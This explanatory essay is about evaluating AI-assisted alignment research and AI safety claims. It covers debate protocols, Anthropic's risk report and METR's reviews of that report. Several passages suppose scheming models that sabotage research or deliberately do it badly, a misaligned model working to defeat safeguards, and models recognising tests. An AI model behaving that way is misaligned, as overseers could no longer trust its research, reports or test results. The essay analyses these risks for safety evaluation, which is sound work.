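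He thinks much depends on whether people can evaluate the work. They can judge the output, by reading an argument or repeating an experiment, or the process that produced it, for example by studying how the system behaves on tasks where the answer is known. Empirical research is the easier place to start because experiments give feedback. Empirical work can also help with conceptual research, whose claims may not be testable by experiment. For example, researchers could plant errors in conceptual arguments and measure how many of them AI-assisted reviewers catch.

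Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate and severe danger, because a system with hidden aims might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that removing this danger isn't enough, because even honest AI systems could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading" safety assessments when many tasks in alignment research lack clear standards of success. If a hundred AI-written reports share one mistaken assumption that human readers also find natural, their agreement will look like strong evidence.

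A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives a reason to expect this problem to last. Companies can measure progress in capabilities by revenue, and they can try again if they fail. They can evaluate alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities research may therefore always be easier to automate. Carlsmith's plan could still work, but progress in evaluating research has to come before companies rely on AI for the conceptual part.

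### Debate and the hidden flaw

Debate is one proposal for judging work that is too long or difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about a claim. One splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to settle. If each claim splits into ten and this happens six times, the judge has to decide only one of the million smallest claims in the full argument.

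Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate this problem. Suppose a debater argues that 8,051 is prime because nothing from 2 to 10 divides it, nothing from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. (Checking up to 90 is enough because 90² is more than 8,051.) Eight of the nine claims are true. The last is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

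Here the opponent can try every number. For a thousand-digit number, fast tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing what divides it. The opponent would know that the argument was wrong but not which claim to dispute, and the debater who made it might not know either. Training a model to write legibly doesn't help, since each claim is already easy to read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job. In their protocol:

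1. The prover splits the question into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the human can judge, and the debaters earn rewards in every round.

The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If one of 1,000 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't exploit these numbers, because it can't tell the false subclaim from the others any better than the estimator can. If all the subclaims are necessary and the judge multiplies their probabilities, the whole argument gets a probability of only 37%. The prover could try to hide another flaw one level down, but with q subclaims this would make the estimator's probability wrong by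 at most 1/q², or one in a million here.

The guarantee assumes stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover has a correct argument with 1,000 necessary steps. The estimator can again assign 99.9% to each, and the prover would struggle to show that the right figure is 100%. The true claim then gets 37%, just like the false one. An argument that needs only 900 of its 1,000 subclaims would still succeed easily. The protocol can therefore reject a true claim if its only known proof is a long chain of necessary steps.

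The theorem also assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly, so it can't settle what counts as deception if the judge misunderstands deception. The honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent. Although the theorem proves that honesty can win, it doesn't guarantee that training will produce debaters that argue honestly.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

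Companies have to decide whether their current models are safe enough to use. Anthropic sets out its reasoning in its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. A third is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

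These claims combine much like the twin-prime estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 5% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. The combined risk is then 2%. But the 40% must be the failure rate against a model that is actually misaligned, which might work to defeat the safeguards. If they would fail 80% of the time in that case, the combined risk is 4%.

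Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

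The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Geometers were in a similar position with Enriques's completeness theorem, which was true although its proof had a gap. Unlike a theorem, though, a conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited may not hold for a more capable successor, which could arrive within months. Anthropic would then need the part of the argument that the reviewers found inadequate.

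Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers could find weak reasoning, but they couldn't run new tests on the models. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

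In November METR published a review, based on much more access, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

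Outside review can still improve an argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public text.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because she finds companies' current claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have companies and outside investigators publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how well the evaluators did their job. Competitors could also copy the methods that work, and shared safety standards could follow.

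A realistic standard for safety claims that nobody can prove is that outsiders can test them. "Our monitoring would probably catch sabotage" gives them little to test. "Our monitor caught 92 of 100 planted attempts, and here are the eight it missed" is still far from a proof, but another team can repeat the experiment, try harder attacks and see whether the detection rate drops.
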